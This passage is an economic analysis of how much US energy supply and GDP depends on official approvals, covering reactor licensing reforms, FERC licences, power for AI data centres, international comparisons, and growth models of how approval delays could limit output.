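An energy licence here means a federal licence to build and run a particular power plant, separate from any building permit. In the United States, reactors and most dams that the federal government doesn't own need one. These kinds of plants supply about a fifth of American electricity but only about 9% of the energy the country uses. Almost none of the generating capacity that companies added in the past year needed an energy licence. Plants that still need one will probably supply less than a tenth of the extra power that AI data centres use this decade.

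Far more of the energy supply needs some kind of official approval, because nearly every large plant, well and pipeline needs permission for its site.

### Reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to agree before a company builds a reactor and again before the company runs it. Under the oldest set of rules, known as Part 50, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The company submits a safety analysis and an environmental report for a reactor at a particular site. NRC staff check that the application is complete enough to review.
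2. Staff review both documents and usually send the company questions. An independent panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also examines the safety case.
3. The NRC holds a hearing, which the law requires even if nobody objects. States, neighbours and others with a stake can ask to contest the application.
4. The NRC issues a construction permit, and its inspectors visit during the work.
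5. The company applies for an operating licence with the final design. It can't load fuel until it has that licence.

Part 52, from 1989, lets a company apply for both permissions at once. It also allows the NRC to certify a design in advance, so staff don't have to review it again at every site. Each site still needs its own licence, so a reactor needs approval for both its design, as an aircraft does, and its site, as a building does.

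The last large American reactors to go through this process were Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia. Their owners applied for a combined licence in 2008 and got it about four years later, in 2012. Construction took more than eleven years, and the reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024. Licensing also slowed construction, because the NRC had to agree to some changes to the plans, but contractors' mistakes and the bankruptcy of Westinghouse, the reactors' designer, probably delayed it more.

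#### The reforms of 2026

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The NRC has since changed several of its rules.

The largest finished change is Part 53, a third route for licensing nuclear reactors, which the NRC completed in March 2026. It is the first new route since Part 52, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, while Part 50 dates from 1956. The old rules assumed a reactor cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other types had to ask for exemptions. The NRC says they no longer need to under Part 53. Applicants must instead support their safety case with measures of risk and keep that analysis up to date for the life of the plant, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

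NEI Magazine reports that NRC officials expect Part 53 to shorten reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of applying. Reviews were already getting faster without it. Under Part 50, NRC staff finished their safety review of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, about a year and a half after accepting the application.

Other changes shorten individual steps in licensing. One companion rule to Part 53 streamlines environmental review, according to Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*. Since 15 May the NRC has had more freedom in how it conducts the mandatory hearing, under its *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026). In November it narrowed the advisory committee's reviews to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies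 (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)). A much broader overhaul, 553 pages long according to Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026), was still a proposal in the summer.

A rule from October lets applicants reuse test data from demonstration reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has authorised. They must still meet the NRC's requirements and point out any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The two departments can authorise some reactors without the NRC, mainly for research, demonstration and national security, but a private company that takes this route still needs official approval.

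These reforms change the wait for a licence but not the share of energy that needs one. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) mentions the executive order's instruction to set up high-volume licensing of microreactors and modular reactors, which could be the part of the order that matters most for an industrial boom. If the NRC approved a small reactor design once and then checked each new site quickly, reactors would be approved more like airliners.

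### Dams and pipelines

Private companies, cities and states need a licence from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for most hydropower dams. A licence usually lasts 30 to 50 years, and renewing one often takes more than five years. Federally owned dams, such as the Hoover Dam, don't need a FERC licence and make up roughly half of American hydropower capacity.

New hydropower licences hardly affect growth today because companies build so few large dams. The United States had 79.4 gigawatts (GW) of conventional hydropower in 2000 and 80.0 GW in May 2026, according to the *Monthly Energy Review* (2026) of the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency.

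An interstate gas pipeline needs a certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which lets the company take land from unwilling owners if it pays them. A gas pipeline within one state needs only that state's approval. FERC has no similar role for new oil pipelines, so their builders deal mainly with the states along the route.

### Gas plants

A large gas-fired power plant needs an air-pollution permit before construction starts. State agencies issue most of these permits under federal law, and a decision commonly takes about a year. Some states, such as Ohio and California, also require a certificate from a state siting board or energy commission. Texas does not require one for a plant that sells into its wholesale market.

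Every gas plant needs site approval, but nobody has to approve the design of its turbine, the most complicated machine in the plant. General Electric's LM6000, a common power-plant turbine, is based on an engine that flies on Boeing 747s and 767s. The aircraft engine needs an FAA type certificate, but the maker can sell the ground version without one.

### Solar farms, wind farms and batteries

Most solar panels, inverters and batteries need third-party certification under local electrical codes. Since July, new models of many foreign-made inverters have also needed the government's conditional approval. American law doesn't require a type certificate for a wind turbine, but lenders usually want one from a private certifier.

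The developer of a solar, wind or battery project also needs local land-use, building or electrical permits. In some states, a state body also takes part in the decision. Battery projects in Oklahoma have gone before the state's Corporation Commission, and some cases were still open in February (OK Energy Today's *U.S. Power Grid to Add Record 86 GW of Capacity in 2026* (2026)).

The developer then needs permission to connect to the grid. The utility or grid operator studies whether the local lines can carry the extra power and tells the developer which upgrades to pay for. It generally can't turn away a developer who pays, but it can keep one waiting for years. For the developer, this has the effect of prior approval, though it is hard to classify because the grid operator is often a private body that owns no share in the project and isn't certifying its safety to the public.

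More than 2,500 GW of projects are stuck in grid connection queues, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in the American Nuclear Society's *IEA report describes nuclear growth and need for grid flexibility*. That is nearly three times the renewable and battery capacity added worldwide in 2025. Developers often apply for more projects than they mean to build, so the queue overstates the lost supply. The IEA thinks better use of existing grids could allow up to 1,600 GW to connect fairly soon.

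The solar industry considers approvals a serious obstacle. Its trade group is pressing Congress to pass a permitting bill that the Senate approved on 19 November, according to Joule Post's *US Battery Storage Passes 200 GWh as Third-Quarter Installations Hit 14.3 GWh* (2026).

### Oil and gas wells

Nearly three-quarters of the energy the United States produces comes from wells, and almost all of those wells needed a drilling permit. According to EIA production figures, natural gas, crude oil and the liquids separated from gas made up 78.7 of the 107.1 quadrillion British thermal units (Btu) produced in 2025.

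Wells also need new approvals much more often than power plants do. Output from a typical shale well falls by more than half in its first year, so companies have to keep drilling to maintain production, whereas a reactor can run for decades on a single licence. Yet American oil and gas production has reached record levels under this system, partly because Texas issues permits quickly. Wells are the best example in the energy supply of hardware that nearly always needs approval but faces little delay.

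### How much of today's energy comes from licensed plants

Nuclear power supplied 8.2 of the 96.3 quadrillion Btu of primary energy that Americans used in 2025, or 8.5%, according to the EIA. Primary energy is the energy in fuels and other sources before anyone converts it. Nuclear power supplied 18% of electricity and made up 7.7% of generating capacity (EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*).

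| Total | Nuclear's share in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Generating capacity | 7.7% |
| Electricity generated | 18% |
| Primary energy, counting reactors' heat | 8.5% |
| Primary energy, counting only reactors' electricity | about 3% |

Reactors' share of capacity understates their share of electricity generation. They produced 90.8% of their maximum possible output in 2024, compared with 34.3% for wind farms and 23.2% for large solar farms, according to EIA figures quoted by the campaign group SUN DAY (2026).

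Nuclear's share of primary energy is lower than its share of electricity mainly because much energy never passes through a power plant. Petroleum alone made up 38% of primary energy in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Is Primary Energy Defined and Used?*, and nearly all of it went into engines, boilers and chemical plants.

The gap would be even wider if the EIA counted all power plants the same way. It counts all the heat a reactor produces, although only about a third of that heat becomes electricity. For solar, wind and hydropower, it counts only the electricity, at 3,412 Btu per kilowatt-hour. EIA's *Changes to the Monthly Energy Review (MER)* explains that the agency adopted this method in September 2023. Before that, it estimated how much fuel a fossil plant would have burned to make the same electricity.

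Primary energy figures count the heat that reactors produce, not just their electricity, which makes nuclear power look much bigger than wind and solar. In the 2025 figures, nuclear supplied 8.2 quadrillion Btu, almost three times the 3.0 from wind and solar combined, though it generated only about as much electricity as they did. Counting only the electricity from reactors, about 2.7 quadrillion Btu, would cut their share of primary energy to about 3%.

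Hydropower produced between 5% and 6% of American electricity. If half of that came from FERC-licensed dams, energy licences cover about 21% of electricity and about 9% of primary energy. Hydropower contributes less than half a percentage point of the primary energy figure.

Low-emission sources produced 43% of the world's electricity in 2025 and renewables produced 34%, according to GreenTech Lead's *Renewables and Nuclear Hit 43% of Global Power Mix in 2025*. That leaves about 9% for nuclear, which is very roughly 5% of the world's primary energy if the reactors' heat is counted. Most large dams outside the United States also need government approval, but the rules vary too much for a good estimate of the total.

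### New capacity

The United States added about 62 GW of solar, battery, wind and gas capacity in the year to 30 September 2026, according to EIA data in Voltgrid News' *EIA* (2026). The figures in the table are net of closures. Nuclear capacity didn't change, and coal capacity fell by 2.7 GW. The hydropower figure comes from the EIA's monthly data and covers the year to May.

| Source | GW added | Energy licence needed? | Main approvals |
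|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 27.6 | No | Local permits, grid connection |
| Batteries | 18.2 | No | Local permits, grid connection |
| Wind | 10.0 | No | Local permits, grid connection |
| Gas | 5.8 | No | Air permit, sometimes a state certificate |
| Hydropower | 0.1 | Yes, unless federal | FERC licence |
| Nuclear | 0 | Yes | NRC licences |

The share needing an energy licence was therefore close to zero. Plans for 2026 look the same. At the start of the year, developers planned to add a record 86 GW, all but about half a gigawatt of it from solar, batteries, wind and gas (EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026)).

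Developers planned to add 24 GW of batteries in 2026 but had added only about 13 GW by the end of September, so the year's total will probably fall short of the plan. Late deliveries, financing problems and slow grid connections can all cause such a shortfall, and the EIA's figures don't separate them.

More than half of the planned batteries and 40% of the planned solar capacity were in Texas. Texas requires few approvals and connects new plants quickly, so its large share fits the idea that site approval matters. But Texas also has cheap land and plenty of sun, and California has the second-largest fleet of batteries even though approvals are much harder to get there.

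According to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), the world added about 800 GW of renewable capacity, almost 110 GW of batteries and 3 GW of nuclear capacity in 2025. It also closed 3 GW of nuclear capacity. Reactors were about 0.3% of the additions. Solar and wind made up more than 95% of the renewable capacity, so at most 5% of it needed a licence, even if all the rest was licensed hydropower.

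#### The same plants under wider definitions

An energy licence is a narrow test. The next table widens it step by step for the United States.

| What counts as approval | Electricity generated in 2025 | Capacity added, year to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A reactor licence | 18% | 0% |
| Any energy licence | about 21% | about 0% |
| An energy licence or an air permit | about 80% | about 9% |
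| Any official approval of the site | nearly all | nearly all |

A reader could correctly cite the top right of this table as evidence that regulation hardly touches new energy supply, or the bottom row as evidence of the opposite. In the bottom row, a county's permit for a solar farm counts the same as a reactor licence, though the county may decide in a few months and the NRC has often taken years.

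The bottom row is still the right one for the gated share, because a plant can't deliver power until it has its last approval.

### Power for AI data centres

Data centres accounted for half of the growth in American electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA. No official statistics show how their owners plan to power new ones. Voltgrid News notes that the EIA has proposed a survey of large computing sites, but the agency's capacity figures don't link new plants to particular customers. Any answer is therefore an estimate based on demand forecasts and deals that companies have announced.

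Most data centres buy power from the grid, so their new supply is mostly the solar, battery, wind and gas capacity described above. Some companies also install gas turbines on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection. The turbines need air permits. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran turbines at its data centre in Memphis for about a year before the county issued a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. Local officials had treated the turbines as temporary and therefore exempt.

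Technology companies have also signed many nuclear deals. Some buy power from reactors that are already licensed, such as Amazon's contract with the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania and Meta's with the Clinton plant in Illinois. These deals may keep old reactors open, but they add little or no new supply and do not depend on a new reactor design.

Two closed reactors are due to restart to supply data centres. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of a unit at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (835 megawatts), and Google has agreed to buy the output of Duane Arnold in Iowa (about 615 megawatts). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must approve each restart. Together the two reactors could produce about 11.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year by the end of the decade.

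Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centres would use between 325 and 580 billion kilowatt-hours in 2028, up from 176 billion in 2023. The two restarted reactors would cover between 3% and 8% of that increase, so less than a tenth of the extra supply this decade needs an energy licence. That range overstates the reactors' share in 2028, because Duane Arnold isn't due back until 2029.

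The share could be much higher in the 2030s. Amazon has said it wants to bring more than 5 GW of X-energy's reactors into service by 2039. Meta's agreements with TerraPower and Oklo cover up to 4 GW, and Google's with Kairos Power covers 0.5 GW. If all of these reactors and the two restarts were running, they would produce about 87 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about a fifth of the increase in the laboratory's high forecast. But demand will have grown further by then, and many of the agreements are only options. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) projects that nuclear power will meet about a fifth of the growth in data centres' demand worldwide up to 2035.

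### Does reactor licensing limit the growth of energy supply?

Reactor licences are the strictest approvals in the energy supply, but US data from the past few decades don't suggest that they have held back growth in total generating capacity. Total capacity grew from 734 GW in 1990 to 1,305 GW in May 2026, while nuclear capacity fell from 99.6 GW to 96.9 GW.

Solar and wind power have grown fast recently, even after allowing for idle hours. At the capacity factors that SUN DAY quotes, the solar and wind farms added in the year to September will produce about 86 billion kilowatt-hours a year, roughly as much as ten or eleven large reactors. American electricity sales rose by 83 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, so these farms, which need no reactor licence, will produce about enough to match that growth.

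That shows only that the supply can grow without new reactors, not how fast it would have grown if reactors had been easy to license. Developers may have chosen solar and gas partly to avoid the NRC. China is a useful comparison because its government wants reactors and approves them in batches. Nine of the ten reactors that the IEA counts as starting construction in 2025 were in China, and all ten have a combined capacity of 12.2 GW. In the same year, China added nearly 370 GW of solar and 117 GW of wind, according to the IEA. Those solar and wind additions will produce far more electricity than the reactors, even though a gigawatt of reactors produces several times as much as a gigawatt of solar panels.

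The comparison is imperfect because China has allowed new reactors only near the coast since the Fukushima accident in 2011, and its factories make the world's cheapest solar panels. But it suggests that a country with a much more willing regulator would still get most of its new electricity from sources other than nuclear.

#### Firm power

Defenders of the claim can reply that annual electricity totals are the wrong measure, because data centres and many factories run day and night and so need firm power, which is available at any hour. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group that favours fossil fuels, reports that FERC expected only 16.4 GW of 30.5 GW of new solar capacity to contribute at the summer peak. The contribution on a winter evening would be about zero.

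A data centre that uses a steady 1 GW needs about 4.3 GW of solar panels to meet its average demand, and at least 16 GWh of batteries to run through 16 hours without useful sun. Those batteries would not carry it through a cloudy week, but they equal a third of the battery capacity Americans installed in the first nine months of 2026, according to Joule Post's figures.

The national fleet of batteries is also small compared with demand. Its capacity passed 200 gigawatt-hours in the third quarter, enough to run the whole country at its average rate for about 24 minutes. The industry forecasts 708 gigawatt-hours for 2030, which would last under an hour and a half. Batteries help a great deal with evening peaks, but they don't yet replace plants that can run for weeks. Over 16% of the large-scale solar capacity added in 2026 had batteries on the same site, and the figure rises to more than 30%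 in plans for the next two years (EIA's *The share of solar generation with co-located battery storage is increasing* (2026)).

Gas, coal and nuclear plants still produced 75% of American electricity in 2025, according to *Solar and Wind Production Skyrocketed Over Past 20Years* by NAM, the manufacturers' lobby group. This firm capacity is barely growing. Under developers' plans for the 12 months from September, gas capacity would rise by 1.7 GW after closures and coal capacity would fall by 3.6 GW.

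Firm power is hard to replace, but it doesn't have to come from reactors. Gas plants also provide it, and they don't need the NRC's approval. The supply of turbines is currently the main limit on new gas plants, since makers of large turbines have orders stretching years ahead. Manufacturers could expand their factories, and an AI-run factory might do so quickly. New gas plants would still need air permits, and many would need interstate pipelines, which require FERC's approval.

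Reactor licensing would limit growth if gas faced such obstacles, or if governments restricted it because of its emissions, while storage for long dark spells remained expensive. The economy's growth rate would then depend on how long nuclear and solar plants take to build as well as to approve, so faster licensing alone wouldn't be enough. Tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050 would eventually mean building reactors at about six times the current rate, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026), and only three new reactors joined the grid in 2025.

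## The combined estimate and other published figures

About 5.6% of American GDP is spent on hardware that needs official approval, and another 1.5% on hardware that needs third-party certification. Most of the 5.6% is construction. Official approval covers a much larger share of investment and of existing capital, and nearly all American energy comes from sites that need an official's permission.

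No agency publishes these percentages. They are an original calculation that combines the estimates for equipment, structures and energy. The table gives a central estimate for each class, with a plausible range in brackets.

| Class | GDP | Private fixed investment | Productive capital stock | Energy supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official approval | 5.6% (4.7–7.1%) | 28% (24–31%) | 32% (24–56%) | Nearly all (9% if only energy licences count) |
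| Third-party certification | 1.5% (0.9–2.2%) | 2% (1–3%) | 4% (2–6%) | About 0% |
| Self-declaration | 6.6% (5–8%) | 15% (13–18%) | 25% (21–30%) | About 0% |
| No prior check | 5.9% (4–8%) | 14% (10–19%) | 38% (13–48%) | A few percent at most |
| Not hardware | 80% | 40% | Not counted | Not counted |

All four columns show direct shares, not gated shares.

The 5.6% consists of 4.7% for construction that needs a building permit, 0.6% for equipment, and 0.3% for wells and mines. Some of the equipment comes from abroad, so the GDP column shows what Americans buy, not what they make.

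Private fixed investment leaves out public works and everything households buy except homes. The share of it that needs official approval is five times the share of GDP that does, because GDP is mostly services. For business investment, which excludes housing, the share is about 20%. The 40% of private fixed investment that isn't hardware is mostly software and research, plus items such as brokers' commissions on home sales.

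The capital column starts from Binder's $34 trillion of productive capital, half of it structures. It assumes that existing structures and machines have the same mix as recent spending on each. About 79% of private structures and 16% of public infrastructure would then need official approval to be rebuilt today. Computers wear out faster than aircraft, so the column probably overstates the self-declared share and slightly understates the officially approved share. Binder's total excludes homes, and adding roughly $30 trillion of them would raise the officially approved share to about 60%.

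The energy column measures primary energy. Certified solar panels usually need an electrical permit as well, so they are in the stricter class rather than under third-party certification.

### Three choices that move the totals

The next table shows how many percentage points each of three choices would add to the approved share.

| Change | GDP | Private fixed investment | Productive capital stock |
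|---|---|---|---|
| Count new road vehicles as officially approved | +2.7 | +4 | +7 |
| Count the workplace rule on listed electrical equipment as third-party certification | +2.0 | +11 | +19 |
| Count all public works, power projects and networks as officially approved | +1.4 | +3 | +23 |

Official approval and third-party certification together cover about 7% of GDP without these changes and 13% with all three. The total rises from 30% to just under half for private fixed investment, and from 36% to about 85% for productive capital.

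The case for the third change is the weakest, because highway departments mostly approve their own drawings. Some highways also need an outside permit, but no statistic separates them from the rest.

### Consumer spending on FDA-regulated products

Some figures used to measure how much of the economy is regulated are much higher than 7%. In its latest annual fact sheet, the FDA (2026) reports that the products it regulates account for about 21 cents of every dollar American consumers spend. It values them at more than $4.1 trillion, or about 13% of GDP.

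Two of the agency's economists, Walker and Nardinelli, explained how their office calculated an earlier version of the figure, 20 cents. The staff used BEA data to add up consumer spending in the categories the FDA oversees: food (except alcohol and the meat the agriculture department regulates), drugs, medical devices, cosmetics, dietary supplements and tobacco. For categories that mix regulated and unregulated goods, such as pet products, they estimated the regulated fraction.

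Food made up about 11 of the 20 cents, and most food needs no prior approval. Cosmetics and dietary supplements don't need it either, according to an archived FDA overview. So probably less than half of the 21 cents is spent on products that need an FDA decision, and most of that is for drugs, which aren't hardware.

The fact sheet also gives figures for estimating the hardware part. Imports of medical devices were worth $94 billion and made up about 49% of the devices used in the United States, which implies a total of roughly $190 billion, or one cent of the 21. Some of that cent pays for simple devices that need no decision. The 21 cents is therefore at least twenty times too high as a measure of hardware approval in the FDA's own field, but it also leaves out everything that other authorities approve, including buildings and aircraft.

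The figure has also changed in ways that are hard to explain by changes in what people buy. The archived overview gives 25 cents, which Walker and Nardinelli thought might be an urban legend. Another edition of the FDA's fact sheet gives 15 cents and values FDA-regulated products at $2.1 trillion. Between that edition and the 2026 one, the value of these products nearly doubled, while the total consumer spending implied by the two sheets rose by only about 40%. The agency has probably changed its method, so comparisons between editions aren't reliable.

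### Trade covered by technical rules

The International Trade Administration (2026), part of the US Commerce Department, links technical rules to 94.1% of American goods exports. *Standards and Regulations* (Okun-Kozlowicki, 2016), the earlier study by one of its analysts that this figure updates, found 92% for American exports and 93% for world exports.

Members of the World Trade Organization must notify each other of planned product rules that could significantly affect trade and that differ from international standards. Okun-Kozlowicki matched these notices to product categories. If any country had notified a rule for a product, the study counted all exports of that product, wherever they were going. For example, only Albania notified a rule on fresh and chilled fish between 2006 and 2015, but the study counted every country's exports of those fish.

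A method like this gives a higher percentage when it includes older notices. Okun-Kozlowicki's estimate was 84% of American exports using notices from 2011 onwards, 92% going back to 2006, and 95% going back to 1995. The notices include drafts, although a sample suggested that about 87% of those without a stated start date had come into force.

There are good grounds for the result, because some technical rule probably does apply to nearly everything that crosses a border. The study left out many rules, since many countries notify few of theirs and it had to drop the more than 40% of notices that named no product category. Okun-Kozlowicki also checked the result against a separate list of European rules compiled by UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, and those rules covered 92% of American exports to the EU.

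But the technical rules counted in the study include nutrition labels, limits on mercury in fish and required tests for lead paint in toys. A company can meet many such rules without getting approval, so the 94% greatly overstates how much trade needs it. American goods exports are about $2.1 trillion a year, according to the FDA's fact sheet, so even 94% of them equals only about 6% of GDP.

The World Bank (2025) reports a similar figure: non-tariff measures affect 90% of global trade, up from 15% in the late 1990s. A non-tariff measure is any policy other than an ordinary customs duty that can affect trade, so the term covers quotas and subsidies as well as product rules. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) links most of these measures to standards.

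Some of the increase from 15% may come from better records. According to UNCTAD and the World Bank's *The Unseen Impact of Non-Tariff Measures* (2018), researchers had until recently collected such data only sporadically and for relatively few countries. That publication's own 90% figure, which is easy to confuse with the newer one, is the share of world trade that the database covered, whether or not any measure applied.

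#### Certificates at the border

UNCTAD's *Key statistics and trends in trade policy 2024* (2025) comes closer to measuring approval. Technical barriers to trade, which include most product rules, covered almost 70% of world trade in 2023. Border measures, such as certification, inspection, quarantine and quotas, covered more than 50%. The data come from about 80 countries that account for roughly 80% of world trade, and UNCTAD warns that they may not be fully representative.

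The 50% still overstates prior approval of hardware. It includes quotas, which limit quantities whether or not a product is safe, and paperwork that no one uses to refuse a shipment. Border measures are also most common for animal products, vegetables and other food. A health certificate for beef counts the same as a certificate for a machine, although the beef exporter needs a new one for each shipment and the machine maker may need only one for the design.

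A better number should be possible, because the classification behind the data has separate codes for product registration, testing, certification and inspection. An analyst could count only the trade in machinery that needs registration or certification. They would still have to read the rules to find out who issues the certificate, because a maker's own declaration can satisfy some of them.

Trade data provide some evidence about goods sold at home, since most of these rules apply equally to domestic products. But they leave out buildings, the largest approved item in the American economy, because buildings don't cross borders. A trade percentage can therefore be too high for goods and still miss most of the approvals in the whole economy.

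### Wages spent on compliance

In *Time for a regulatory reset*, published in December 2025, OECD economists Andrews, Duran-Franch and Turban estimated that 4.2% of American wages in 2024 paid for work caused by regulation, up from 4.0% in 2012. The 2024 wages for this work came to about $521 billion, or 1.8% of GDP.

Most jobs include some tasks connected with rules, such as filling in forms, preparing for audits or checking that a product meets a standard. The economists score each occupation by how much of its work consists of such tasks, then weight the scores by wages or employment. Among American states, the share of wages paid for these tasks ranges from 3.5% in Idaho to nearly 5% in states such as New Jersey.

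These percentages measure a cost, so they can't be compared directly with the share of output that needs approval. Suppose a company spends $200,000 of staff time getting a $10 million warehouse through permitting. The OECD method counts the $200,000, while the direct share counts the whole $10 million. As an estimate of the approved share, the 1.8% would be far too low for construction, and it would include a lot of spending unrelated to hardware, such as banks' compliance departments.

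The measure also misses most of the cost of waiting, since a plant waiting idle for its licence needs few people to fill in forms. Andrews and colleagues find that the average increase in compliance costs in American states between 2012 and 2023 was associated with roughly 0.5% lower labour productivity. That result covers all kinds of rules, so it doesn't isolate the effect of approvals.

Regulatory tasks took up 3.9% of employment in Europe in 2023, compared with 3.2% in the United States. The gap in the approved share appears to be much larger.

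### The European Union

If European product rules were applied to American spending, hardware that needs official approval would account for about 8.0% of GDP instead of 5.6%, because the rules would add cars and trucks, which account for far more spending than the medical devices they would remove.

Investment in buildings and other structures is about 10.5% of GDP in the EU, while construction spending is 6.6% of GDP in the United States. Some of that gap exists because the European figure includes taxes and fees that the American one leaves out. If 71% of the European total needs a building permit, as in the United States, construction that needs a permit would be about 7.5% of the EU's GDP.

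Europeans spend about €430 billion a year on roughly 12.5 million new cars, vans and trucks, which adds 2.3% of GDP. Aircraft add perhaps 0.2%, bringing spending that needs official approval to about 10% of GDP. Building rules differ between member states, and the American permit rate is only a stand-in for them. Using the American range of 59% to 81% gives a total between about 9% and 11%.

### China

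Chinese law sorts whole investment projects into three groups. Government-funded projects need government approval. A company's own project needs official "verification" if its type is on a national list, which includes nuclear plants, large dams and new airports. For any other project, the company only has to file the details, usually online.

Approval and verification both count as official approval because the authority can refuse, while a filing normally doesn't count. The great majority of company projects only need filing, but the projects on the list are much bigger than average. Investment is about 40% of China's GDP, so if 30% of it by value needs approval or verification, that is 12% of GDP. The 30% is a guess, and anything from 20% to 40% seems possible, which would give 8% to 16% of GDP.

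A company that has filed its project usually still needs planning and construction permits before it can start building, much as an American developer does. Structures make up around two-thirds of Chinese investment, or 27% of GDP. If the American permit rate of 71% applied in China, structures worth about 19% of GDP would need a building permit.

A project that only requires filing can also be banned in practice. In industries with too much capacity, such as steel and cement, the central government has told local authorities not to accept filings for projects that add more. A steelmaker may therefore be unable to build a new mill even though, on paper, the project needs no approval.

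| Case | Official approval as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| United States | 5.6% |
| American spending under EU product rules | 8.0% |
| European Union | About 10% |
| China, counting only project approval and verification | About 12% |
| China, counting only building permits | About 19% |

The Chinese rows leave out equipment, and adding them together would count many projects twice. They are also based on weaker data than the American estimate.

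The two Chinese rows differ because they count different laws. China's 19% is higher than the 4.7% of American GDP that needs a building permit only because China builds more relative to its GDP, since both figures use the same permit rate. A country in an industrial boom would probably invest at a rate closer to China's than to that of the United States today, so the share of its GDP that needs approval could rise a great deal without any change in the law.

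## How much growth approval can hold back

Under Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978, a small percentage change in an industry's productivity changes GDP by that percentage multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. For example, if an industry with sales worth 2% of GDP produces 10% more from the same inputs, GDP rises by about 0.2%.

The theorem uses sales, not value added, because better methods save bought-in materials as well as the industry's own labour. It assumes competitive markets in which workers and machines are already used where they are worth most, so moving a few of them after a small change makes almost no further difference. The result doesn't depend on what the industry produces.

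Americans spend about 5.6% of GDP on hardware that needs official approval. Under the rule, if approval made all of it 10% more expensive to produce, GDP would be about 0.6% lower. Spread over a decade, this one-time loss would lower annual growth by about 0.06 percentage points.

Adding delivery times to the theorem barely changes this. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2025), in *Echoes and delays*, derive a version in which an industry counts for less the longer its goods take to arrive, because people value later gains less. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a three-year delay lowers the industry's weight by about 14%. But they assume that firms always spend the same fraction of their costs on each input, however scarce it becomes, which rules out the case in which approval could do the most damage.

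### When nothing can replace the missing input

Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends it to large ones, whose effect also depends on how easily buyers can replace the scarce good, which industries use it, and whether workers and machines can move to where the shortage is. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that these factors roughly tripled the damage that the 1970s oil shocks did to world output.

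A small example shows how far the theorem can go wrong. Suppose approved hardware makes up 5% of what an economy uses:

$$Y = \left(0.95\,x^{\rho} + 0.05\,z^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $z$ is the supply of approved hardware, $x$ is the supply of everything else, and both start at 1. As in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, a lower $\rho$ means one input is a worse replacement for the other. The table shows how much output falls if $z$ shrinks while $x$ stays the same.

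| Cut in approved hardware | Hulten's theorem | $\rho = -1$ | $\rho = -4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 13% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 31% | 79% |

The theorem's estimate works well for the 10% cut but is too low by a factor of seven or more for the 90% cut. With $\rho = -1$, the 90% cut also raises the approved share from 5% to 34% of spending, because buyers bid up the price of what little is available. A share measured in ordinary times is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a severe shortage.

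Extra approved hardware raises output by much less than a shortage lowers it. With $\rho = -1$, even an unlimited supply of approved hardware would raise output by only about 5%, because everything else would then be in short supply.

### Weak links

In economics, a weak link is an input that holds back everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use the idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I* to forecast how AI will affect growth. In their model, producing anything requires many tasks, none of which can fully replace another. If machines could do every task but one in unlimited amounts, total output would still equal the output of the remaining task.

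They first apply the model to the past. Machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than the people doing comparable work. But most of the benefit came from giving machines new tasks. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks after 1950 but machines had kept improving at the same pace, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

In Jones and Tonetti's projections, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. They describe the numbers as preliminary, and they had to ask ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year, which they call a "heroic measurement".

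Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise concludes that growth can't speed up much until AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth rises to 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, expects at least 30% by then because automation will come sooner.

Jones and Tonetti's weak links are tasks that machines can't yet do as cheaply as people. An approval could remain a weak link even after AI can do every task, because the law may still require a hearing and an official's decision. But a legislature can remove this kind of weak link with one vote, which it can't do for a technically hard task.

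### An economy that rebuilds itself

To estimate what approval could hold back, one needs to know how fast industry could grow without it. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) calculates this for an economy in which AI has replaced all human labour but technology has otherwise stood still. The calculation has five steps:

1. Binder starts from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what about 400 industries buy from one another. The figures for steel, for example, show how much ore, coal and electricity go into a dollar's worth of it.
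2. Other official statistics add the buildings and machines that each industry uses, and how fast they wear out.
3. Robots and computers replace every worker. In the central case a robot body costs $30,000. Working nearly around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself in about six weeks.
4. All output goes back into production, so nobody consumes anything.
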